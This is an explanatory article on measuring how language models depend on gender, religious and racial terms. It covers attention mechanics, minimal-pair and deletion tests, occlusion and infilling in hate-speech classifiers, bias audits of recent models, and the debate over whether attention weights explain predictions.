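# Perturbing attention to test how language models use gender, religious and racial terms

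## How attention works and what it means to explain an output

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Those probabilities can depend on social attribute terms, words such as "she", "Muslim" or "Black" that mark a person's gender, religion or race. Some of the dependence comes from the training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. To measure the dependence, researchers either change the term in the prompt or keep the prompt and change how the network processes the term.

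*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which mainly studies versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, gives an example using the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "she" a probability of about 22.4% as the next word and "he" about 3.1%. When "man" replaces "nurse", "she" falls to 2.4% and "he" rises to 31.5%. What would show that the word caused the change?

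Vig and colleagues treat editing a prompt as an experiment and compare it to a drug trial. A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns what drug B would have done for the same patient, but a researcher can run a prompt through a language model again with one word changed and compare the two sets of probabilities. Everything else is the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the edit.

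It is less clear what the edit changed. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes an occupation and adds a gender, so the move from "she" to "he" mixes the two effects. A minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the social attribute term, is a tighter test. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) contains one. In its example, a cleaner eats more than a laborer "because he works harder", and the model has to decide who "he" is. When the sentence is grammatical, the model correctly picks the cleaner. The researchers then added mistakes of the kind that language learners make. With "she" in the faulty sentence, the model still picked the cleaner in 8 runs out of 10, but with "he" it picked the laborer in most runs. Only the pronoun differs between the two faulty sentences, so the pronoun accounts for the switch. But the model answered correctly with "he" in the grammatical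 version, so the pronoun's effect depends on the words around it, and a result for one wording may not hold for another.

Neither experiment reveals what happens between the prompt and the answer. For that one has to know what the network does with a word.

### From words to attention weights

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which may be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", without one. An uncommon religious or ethnic term can likewise be split into several tokens, and altering the term then requires altering all of them.

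Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 in the largest version of GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately.

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, explain these as three roles for the same token. The query represents the token when it is the current one and is being compared with the tokens before it. The key represents it when it is an earlier token being compared with the current one. The value is what the token contributes to the head's output,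 in proportion to the attention it receives.

To get the attention score for a pair of tokens, the head takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head's output at a position is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line, which comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

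Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In that first transformer d was 64, so the head divided each dot product by 8. Without the division, large dot products can cause numerical trouble and weaken the signal the network learns from.

A model that generates text from left to right must not use words that come later. A causal mask therefore sets the score for every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. In "The nurse said that", the position of "nurse" can draw on "The" and on itself, while "that" can draw on all four words. In a minimal pair, everything before the social attribute term is therefore identical in the two runs, and any difference must start at the term and spread rightwards.

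Suppose one head, at the position of "that", computes the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four words. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 11.48.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| said | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| The | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

A score of zero does not mean zero attention: "that" still receives 9%, and even the negative score leaves "The" with 3%. Scores have no fixed zero point at all. Add 5 to each of them, making 7, 6, 5 and 4, and every entry in the third column grows by the same factor, e⁵ or about 148. So does the total. The factor cancels and the weights come out as before. In general, for any constant c,

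e^(s + c) / Σ e^(s′ + c) = e^s / Σ e^s′

where s is the score in question and the sum runs over all the scores s′ in the row. Only the gaps between scores matter, and a gap of 1 always makes one weight about 2.7 times the other. Multiplication is a different matter. Doubling the four scores widens the gaps and gives weights of about 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.00, something to remember when a method turns down attention to a term by rescaling its scores.

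A token's contribution also depends on its value, which the head multiplies by the attention weight. Values are vectors, but for simplicity we can treat them as single numbers: 0.1 for "nurse", 1 for "said", 1 for "that" and 10 for "The". The contributions are then about 0.06, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.32. "The" contributes the most, even though it gets only 3% of the attention. Researchers have debated at length whether attention weights explain outputs, and cases like this are one reason to doubt that they do.

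### The residual stream, and why positions stop standing for words

The output of a head does not replace the vector at its position. The network adds it on. Elhage and colleagues describe each position as having a residual stream, a running sum that begins with the token's own vector and to which each layer adds its results. After the last layer the stream at position i is

final vector at i = starting vector at i + Σ (attention output at i + feedforward output at i)

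with the sum running over all the layers. The heads within a layer add to the stream independently of one another. Textbooks usually present a layer's heads as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up the results. A researcher can therefore take out one head's term and leave the other heads in that layer as they were. Later layers are another matter, because they take the altered sum as their input and may respond to it.

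Jurafsky and Martin note that attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information from one position to another. At the start of the first layer, the position of "said" holds only the word and its place in the sentence. By the end of that layer, it may also hold information from "nurse". In the second layer, a head at "that" could then give "said" a high weight and "nurse" almost none, and still pick up information that came from "nurse". The second layer's queries and keys are also computed from these mixed vectors, so the information moved in the first layer affects where the second layer attends.

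After the first layer, the position of "she" also holds information from the words before it, and later positions hold some information from "she". A weight on that position is therefore no longer a weight on the word alone. Elhage and colleagues observe that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Blocking attention to the term only in the upper half of a network could have little effect, even if the term mattered a great deal, because its information may already have moved to other positions.

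Some of the information that attention moves between words is grammatical. In models slightly larger than the one- and two-layer models they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun and verb form. A model needs this kind of information to follow "The man said that" with "he", so finding a head that carries gender is not by itself evidence of unfair treatment.

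Changing a word gives it a new key, which alters how much attention it gets, and a new value, which alters what the attention brings back. The same paper suggests a thought experiment to separate these two effects. The model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with the weights frozen at those values. In the nurse example, one could freeze the weights from "The nurse said that" and replace "nurse" with "man". Any remaining change in the predictions of "he" and "she" must come from the content that the heads move.

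### Putting a number on a change in the output

To predict the next token, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Most probes work with the logarithm of a probability, the log-probability, which is zero for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. The cross-entropy for a single token is the log-probability of the actual next token with its sign reversed, so it is lower when the model gave that token a higher probability. For a longer text, Jurafsky and Martin define it as the average over all the tokens.

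After "The nurse said that", the word "she" has a log-probability of −1.50 in natural logarithms, so its cross-entropy is 1.50. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the cross-entropy of "she" to 3.73 and lowers that of "he" from 3.47 to 1.16. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) uses the same quantity. In its example, "fries" has a cross-entropy of 1.72 after "Ben likes to eat burgers and", or a probability of about 18%. *ATMAN* suppresses attention to each word of the prompt in turn and records how the cross-entropy changes.

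Logarithms are useful because they turn the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, into a sum. The sum falls with each added token, so long answers tend to look less likely than short ones regardless of content. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes most of this effect.

An effect can look large or small depending on how it is measured. In the nurse example, "he" became about ten times as likely, a rise of 2.3 in log-probability and 28 percentage points in probability. A word that goes from 0.001% to 0.01% has the same rise in log-probability, but hardly anyone using the model would ever see the difference. Vig and colleagues divide the probability of "he" by that of "she", and this ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1. The ratio measures only the contrast between those two words. It leaves out all others, including "they", which the researchers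 studied in separate experiments.

Counting answers is cruder than any of these. The result for the cleaner, 8 runs in 10, comes from sampled text, so another ten runs might well have given 7 or 9. The next-token probability for a fixed prompt has no sampling error, but it covers only one token of the answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output might be a map of attention weights or the model's own account of its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties, either of which an explanation can have without the other. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

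When the faulty sentence about the cleaner used "she", the model wrote that the pronoun logically refers to the subject who works harder, namely the cleaner. That explanation would be just as plausible with "he", but with "he" the model mostly chose the laborer. The stated rule therefore cannot be the whole reason for the model's answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. Something similar could happen with a tool that screens job applications. Few people would question a map that highlights qualifications and leaves "she" blank, because that is what they hope to see.

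Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. People who could tell that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and argue that plausibility is an aim of whoever gives the explanation, not a property of the explanation.

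A more direct test is to erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Social attribute terms often violate this assumption. If a prompt contains both "she" and "her", erasing one may not change the prediction because the other still indicates the gender.

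Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation is simpler than the model and what it omits will matter for some inputs. A determined critic can therefore nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This seems the right standard for probes of social attribute terms too. A method might do well on pronouns in short sentences but badly on a page of advice to a Muslim job applicant, and one overall verdict would hide the difference.

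### Observing a weight and intervening on it

Observing an attention weight means running the model and reading the number, such as the 0.64 on "nurse" in the table. Intervening means changing that number, letting the rest of the network run, and comparing the new output with the old. Seminar slides from Imperial College London (2026) classify attention patterns as evidence of association and ablation, the removal of a component, as an intervention.

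A head can give "nurse" an attention weight of 0.64 even when the prediction hardly depends on it, because the word's value vector may be small or a later layer may cancel what the head added. Vig and colleagues make a similar criticism of probing classifiers, small models that researchers train to detect a property such as gender in a network's internal vectors. A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat pictures of attention as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test by intervening.

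The choice of intervention depends on the claim. Swapping "he" for "she" tests whether the output depends on the word, but not the route through the model by which the word affects the output. Changing a weight or removing a head tests one such route. A negative result from this second kind of test is harder to interpret than a positive one. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either alone may barely change the output, though removing both would change it a great deal.

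## Masking, deleting or replacing the term in the text

Changing a term in the prompt doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the method also works on commercial models that return only text. The researcher chooses the terms, writes minimal pairs, fixes an outcome measure, changes the term and compares the outputs. Keeping to that order is best because a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the outputs can easily end up with the one that shows the largest effect.

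### Choosing the terms and writing the pairs

Terms can be taken from a trained model. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) trained a simple classifier to recognise hate speech and picked 25 identity words from those that weighed most heavily in its decisions. The list, reprinted in *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021), has "muslim" but not "christian" and "women" but not "men", and some entries, such as "religion", do not refer to a person. Such a list is good enough for removing words, but swapping them requires terms that come in sets, like those in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025): black and white for race, female and male for gender, and Christian, Muslim and Jewish for religion.

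In the minimal pairs, only these terms should differ. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) introduces a patient as "a 38-year-old Black woman" and varies race and sex across eight combinations, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. This is fairly easy in English, though pronouns and the occasional "a" or "an" must change too, but it is harder in Spanish. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) gives the example "Ella es" ("she is"), followed by a blank for the occupation. A model that fills in *ingeniera*, the feminine form of "engineer", may only be following the grammar. The paper therefore leaves both the pronoun and the occupation blank and offers the model complete pairs, he with the masculine noun or she with the feminine one.

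A pair can also fail to reveal bias because the rest of the prompt already contains the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and asked four models to assess the pain. Two of the models repeated the patient's number every time. No bias could have shown up in those answers, so Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main study.

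Editing the text is safe for terms that the model splits into several tokens, since the model tokenizes the new text afresh, although a longer term pushes everything after it to a later position. Scoring tokens one at a time can cause problems with these terms. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, found that "Passage", which their models split in two, got a lower score than "Question", which stayed whole, probably because either half largely reveals the other. When they replaced only the second half, the prompt began with "Passentence". The pieces of a split term therefore have to change together. If only separate scores are available, Wang and colleagues offer a rule for texts with several identity tokens, which is to keep the score with the largest absolute value. Adding or averaging the scores gave them similar results.

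### Choosing the outcome measure

Let x be the original prompt, x′ the prompt after the change, and y a continuation, such as the next word or a whole answer. The simplest measure is the difference in log-probability:

Δ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

It is positive if the original term made y more likely. Often the question is which of two continuations, a or b, the model prefers. The measure is then the ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x), and the change in its logarithm is

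[log p(a | x) − log p(b | x)] − [log p(a | x′) − log p(b | x′)]

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses this form and calls the two continuations the target and the foil. Anything that makes both more likely by the same factor cancels out. In the nurse example, the log ratio of "he" to "she" rises by 4.55.

For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 scenarios in which someone makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They ran each scenario with four races and two genders, and once more with neither stated. They then measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Stating race and gender moved this value by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small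 open model, and 3.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The averages use absolute values, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the ratio by 47, which is enough to take an undecided model from 50% "yes" to 98%. But a model that starts at a log ratio of 10 and drops by 3.85 still answers "yes" 99.8% of the time. The measure therefore includes many shifts that would not change a decision.

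Individual unfairness covers cases with more than two groups. Let G be the set of groups, f(x) the probability of the class that the model predicts for text x, and x^(g′) the same text with group g′ in place of the group it names. Wang and colleagues define

IU(x) = | f(x) − (1 / (|G| − 1)) · Σ f(x^(g′)) |

where |G| is the number of groups and the sum runs over all the groups except the original one. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, and the same comment 40% with "Christians" and 60% with "Jews". The other two average 50%, so the individual unfairness is 20 percentage points. With 50% and 90% instead, they would average 70% and the score would be zero, although each swap changes the output by 20 points. With three or more groups it is safer to report the separate differences as well.

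A low average score can also occur alongside unequal error rates. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a model Google built to fill in hidden words, to detect toxic comments. Its average individual unfairness for race was 3.17 points. Adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped reduced this to 0.50, but the gap between Black and white groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed rose from 10 to 18 points. Real comments about two groups differ in more than the group's name, and a swap cannot detect errors caused by the other differences.

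### Deleting a term and replacing it

Deletion tests what the model would do if the text named no group, and replacement tests what it would do if the text named another group. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model reads an application from someone who "volunteers for a Muslim charity" and recommends an interview with a probability of 65%. The probability is also 65% with "a Christian charity", but 80% with "a charity". Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" has no effect because the model treats the two religions alike, while deleting "Muslim" shows that mentioning either religion lowers the probability by 15 points. If the probabilities were instead 80% with "Muslim", 90% with "Christian" and 80% with neither, deleting "Muslim" would have no effect, but replacing it with "Christian" would show a 10-point advantage for Christians.

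The data from Christian and Mazor contain both comparisons. Stating a race and gender made Qwen more inclined to say "yes" on average, whichever group was stated. Both models also favoured Black people, and Qwen favoured women. The shifts of 1.34 and 3.85 are deletion effects, and they include any effect of changing "he" or "she" to "they".

A text that names no group is also not always neutral to the model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models guess the race of the person writing a prompt. When the prompt gave no clue, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B nearly always guessed White, while GPT-5.2 mostly chose "unknown". For the first two models, deleting "Black" may therefore have nearly the same effect as replacing it with "White".

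Telling a model to ignore a term does not have the same effect as deleting it. Christian and Mazor asked their models to answer as they would if they did not know the person's race and gender. This instruction moved the answers further from the ones the models gave when the text left this information out. The average distance rose from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1.

### Hiding identity words from hate-speech classifiers

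Occlusion means hiding part of the input and measuring how the output changes. It is one of 16 explanation methods that Wang and colleagues compared. Kennedy and colleagues used a version of it in 2020 to find out why hate-speech classifiers raised so many false alarms. For example, their BERT classifier labelled a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech. The sentence contained the word "black".

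They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Of these posts, 2,027 counted as hateful. To score a word or phrase p, they replaced it with padding tokens, which carry no content, and recorded the drop in s, the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "non-hate". Because the effect of a word depends on its neighbours, they had a language model write many alternative neighbours and averaged the drop over all of them:

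φ(p) = average of [s(x) − s(x without p)]

Words such as "muslim", "jews" and "mexican" were among the 20 most important. The researchers then collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 identity words and assumed that none was hate speech. The classifier labelled 78% of them correctly. After the researchers removed the 25 words from both the training posts and the test texts, it labelled 90% correctly, but the share of real hate speech it caught on Gab fell from 67% to 60%.

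Removing words from the training data produces a new model trained without them. The result shows how useful the words were for the task, whereas the occlusion score measures how much the original model relied on them. As an alternative to removal, Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the occlusion scores of the 25 words near zero. A mild penalty raised accuracy on the newspaper articles to 83% with no loss on Gab, and a stronger one raised it to 90% with a small loss on Gab.

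Purohit and colleagues repeated the experiments, and almost all their scores on the Gab data were lower. Removing the words again raised accuracy on the newspaper articles, from 70% to 84%. This time it lowered the Gab score by only about 2 points on a combined measure of precision and recall, well within the variation between training runs. The problem also depends on the training data. When Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, it classified 92% of the newspaper articles correctly without any words removed, and removing identity words made hardly any difference.

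### Text unlike anything the model was trained on

Removing a word from a sentence, or replacing it with padding, may produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of someone who trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its decisions by replacing the word with a mask token, the special token that marks a hidden word. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The data cannot have determined that output, so it depends largely on the developers' choice of settings and the random numbers the network started from. The explanation therefore partly reflects those factors, although readers expect it to show what the model learned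 from its data.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from texts for BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Each method removed the same random tokens, up to 80% of a text, and the researchers took a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was strange to the model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked all attention to them. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and setting their vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did.

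The ranking differs for models that generate text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh altered film reviews and measured the likelihood that Google's Gemma-2b assigned to the results. They classed an altered text as unusual if its likelihood was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three methods of choosing which tokens to alter.

| Treatment of the chosen tokens | Unusual texts, model fine-tuned on the reviews | Unusual texts, general instruction-following model |
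|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Attention to them set to zero | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Replaced with words from another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so mask tokens were at least part of its training. They are about the worst choice for Gemma, which was trained to predict the next word and is closer than BERT to the chatbots people use. The procedure altered between 10% and 50% of each text, so hiding a single "she" should do less damage than the table shows.

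Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with most of their tokens missing, so that such texts are no longer outside its training distribution. This lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on average and improved the models' robustness to missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. But it changes the model, so it doesn't help someone audit a system already in use.

### Filling the gap with other words

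Infilling leaves the model alone and repairs the text. A second language model writes something plausible into the gap, usually many times over, and the researcher averages the results. For models that generate text, Shilpika and colleagues do without the second model. Their score for a token is

A = log [ p(r | x) / Σ p(w | rest of x) · p(r | x with w) ]

where r is the response and w runs over every token in the vocabulary. The denominator is the probability of the response with the token averaged away, each replacement counting in proportion to how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The model's own next-token probabilities are enough to work out these weights.

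Both kinds of infilling work poorly when the context makes the word easy to predict. If "her" appears later in the sentence, "she" is by far the most likely filler. The average then consists mostly of the original sentence, so the score is near zero even if gender matters a great deal. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* when they tried BERT for infilling, because it kept proposing the same few common words. They switched to a version of GPT-2 that writes fillers of one to seven tokens. They trained it only on harmless text, because otherwise it might fill a gap next to "Muslims" with something hateful, which the classifier would correctly flag.

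### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues used their infilling model to split the importance of a word into two parts. A word is necessary for a prediction if changing it tends to change the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction tends to survive as long as the word stays, whatever happens to the rest of the text. In symbols, for a word a at position i and a prediction y,

necessity = P( prediction becomes y′ when a′ replaces a | the text has a at i and prediction y )

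sufficiency = P( prediction becomes y when a replaces a′ | the text has a′ at i and prediction y′ )

with a′ any other word, y′ the other prediction, and the probabilities taken over texts similar to the original. In practice, the researchers masked random sets of words and filled the gaps. Sets that included the word gave its necessity and sets that left it in place gave its sufficiency, with about 100 altered texts per word.

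They trained six BERT classifiers to detect either hate speech or the broader category of abuse, using three datasets named after their first authors, Founta, Davidson and Vidgen. They then measured the two scores for "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful test sentences such as "I hate women". They also counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, such as "I love women".

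| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

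Where sufficiency was high, the classifier usually flagged harmless sentences too. With five of the six classifiers, the word "Muslims" was enough on its own in most cases. For the first classifier in the table, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in the sentence "These women disgust me so much". When "Muslims" replaced "women", that necessity fell to 0.2, so the classifier mostly labeled the sentence hateful even without the word "disgust".

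Low necessity pointed to a different fault, which was flagging angry sentences about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups (0.54 and 0.65) and flagged 37% of these sentences. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none. A single importance score can miss such differences. SHAP, a popular method that gives each word one number, gave "Muslims" similar scores for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), but the Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier only 22%.

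### Swapping groups in current models

These classifiers are small and old, and today's general-purpose models may not share their faults. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models read medical cases, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers compared the results for each patient with those for a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. A milder correction within each configuration left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek with reasoning enabled offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage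 points more often than White men.

The study gives much stronger evidence about pain ratings than about opioids. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the clinician's cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one to anyone else more often. Changing the patient's identity also changed answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

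This result seems hard to reconcile with the large shifts that Christian and Mazor found, but the two studies used different tasks, models and measures. Young and Matthews recorded the models' answers, while Christian and Mazor recorded the log ratio of "yes" to "no", which can shift a lot without changing the answer. The answers matter more to a hospital, but the log ratio is better for finding out whether a model uses the term at all.

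*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses moral dilemmas to test for bias, including religious bias, which neither of the other two studies covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed bias in favour of Muslims in 15.2% of its decisions and against them in 7.9%, a net advantage of 7.3 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also favoured Muslims, by a net 3.5 and 4.8 points. The largest net bias among these three models was DeepSeek's 15.8 points against Hispanic people. Net figures can mislead in the same way as individual unfairness. Claude's decisions about Asian people showed bias in their favour in 18.7% of cases and against them in 16.7%, a net of only 2 points.

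### Names, dialect and other clues

Real prompts seldom contain a label like "Black woman". They are more likely to contain a name, a pronoun or a way of speaking, any of which can indicate the same group, so a deletion that misses these cues is incomplete. When Christian and Mazor let Qwen remove race and gender from prompts by itself, it left gendered pronouns in 65% to 78% of the prompts.

Such clues also carry other information. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and Young and Matthews found that a single name can produce an apparent group effect. When names were the only clues, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. The study used two names for each group, and nearly all of the effect came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' pain was rated 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points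 higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other White man.

Tonneau and colleagues tested how similarly different clues to a user's race affect a model's answers. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice, and signalled race through an explicit label, a first name, earlier conversations or dialect. For each clue, they recorded how the answers changed compared with the same prompt without a clue. These changes depended more on the type of clue than on the race it signalled. Under the same type of clue, the changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation for the same group under different types of clue was only 0.66.

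The direction of the bias also varied between clues. In eight of the study's nine combinations of task and model (three of each), at least two clues pointed in clearly opposite directions. An audit using only one kind of clue would have contradicted the majority of clues about a third of the time for race and a quarter of the time for gender.

Part of the reason is that models often fail to recognise the group. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names. A model's answers can also change when it doesn't recognise the group. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user was Black from African American Vernacular English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. It may have been responding to the wording itself. Either way, users get different advice because of how they write, and a test that only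 swaps "Black" and "White" would miss this. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of clue and reporting each one separately.

### When the term should matter

An effect counts as bias only if the right answer does not depend on the term, and sometimes it does. Balkır and colleagues point out that "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not, so a good classifier has to react to "women". In their terms, the word should have high necessity and low sufficiency. Slurs are an even clearer case, and Wang and colleagues left texts with slurs out of their tests because a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

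*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) gives two more examples. "Muslims are grieving" is negative and mentions a group but is not abusive. "You are so smart for a woman" contains a compliment, but the word "woman" makes it an insult. The paper also examines how positive and negative words affected a toxicity classifier that its developers had already trained to reduce bias against identity terms. In sentences of the form "They are ...", negative adjectives, but not positive ones, pushed the classifier towards "toxic". When the sentence named a group instead of "they", neutral and sometimes even positive adjectives also did so for some kinds of toxicity.

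To test advice and decisions about people, researchers usually choose questions whose answer should be the same whatever the person's gender, religion or race. The salary prompts in the study by Tonneau and colleagues give the job, city, education and experience, so the user's race should not change the answer. Such questions are harder to choose in medicine. One of the cases that Young and Matthews wrote themselves was a sickle cell crisis. The disease is more common among Black people, so a doctor might reasonably consider race when making the diagnosis, but race is no reason to treat the pain differently once the diagnosis is known. The researchers repeated part of their analysis without this case, and their conclusions stayed the same.

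## Reading attention weights without changing them

Another way to study a social attribute term is to run the model once and look at how much attention the term gets. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, removed each opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained several classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. It read each biography in both directions and produced a vector for each word that also reflected the words around it. A single attention layer then gave each word one weight, and the prediction depended on the weighted sum of the vectors.

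De-Arteaga and colleagues trained this network once on complete biographies and once on biographies without first names or words such as "she" and "his", to see whether the second version relied on other clues to gender. To find possible clues, they trained a similar network to guess gender from the stripped biographies, which it did with 68.2% accuracy, and added up the attention each word received. "Women", "husband" and "mother" received the most. For every occupation, the occupation classifier trained on stripped biographies gave "women" larger weights than the one trained on complete biographies. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was using the word as a proxy for gender.

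The weights might also rise for a simpler reason. They have to sum to 1, so removing some words leaves more attention for the others. If "she" and "her" took 20% of the attention in a biography, deleting them would raise every other weight by a quarter, even if the remaining scores stayed the same.

Another finding is harder to explain in this way. When given complete biographies, the network trained without gender words paid much more attention to "she" than the version trained on complete biographies did, despite never having seen the word in training. The researchers attribute this to the network's initial word vectors, which came from a much larger body of text and already placed "she" near related words. Attention weights can't show whether "she" changed the predictions, but a swap test can, at least for the version trained on complete biographies. When first names were removed and the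 other gender words swapped, 4.6% of that version's predictions changed.

### Different weights, same prediction

In the same year, a dispute began over whether to read attention weights this way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on recurrent networks with one attention layer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and medical records, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference).

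They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a word's input, and the leave-one-out score shows how far the output moves when the word is deleted. To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

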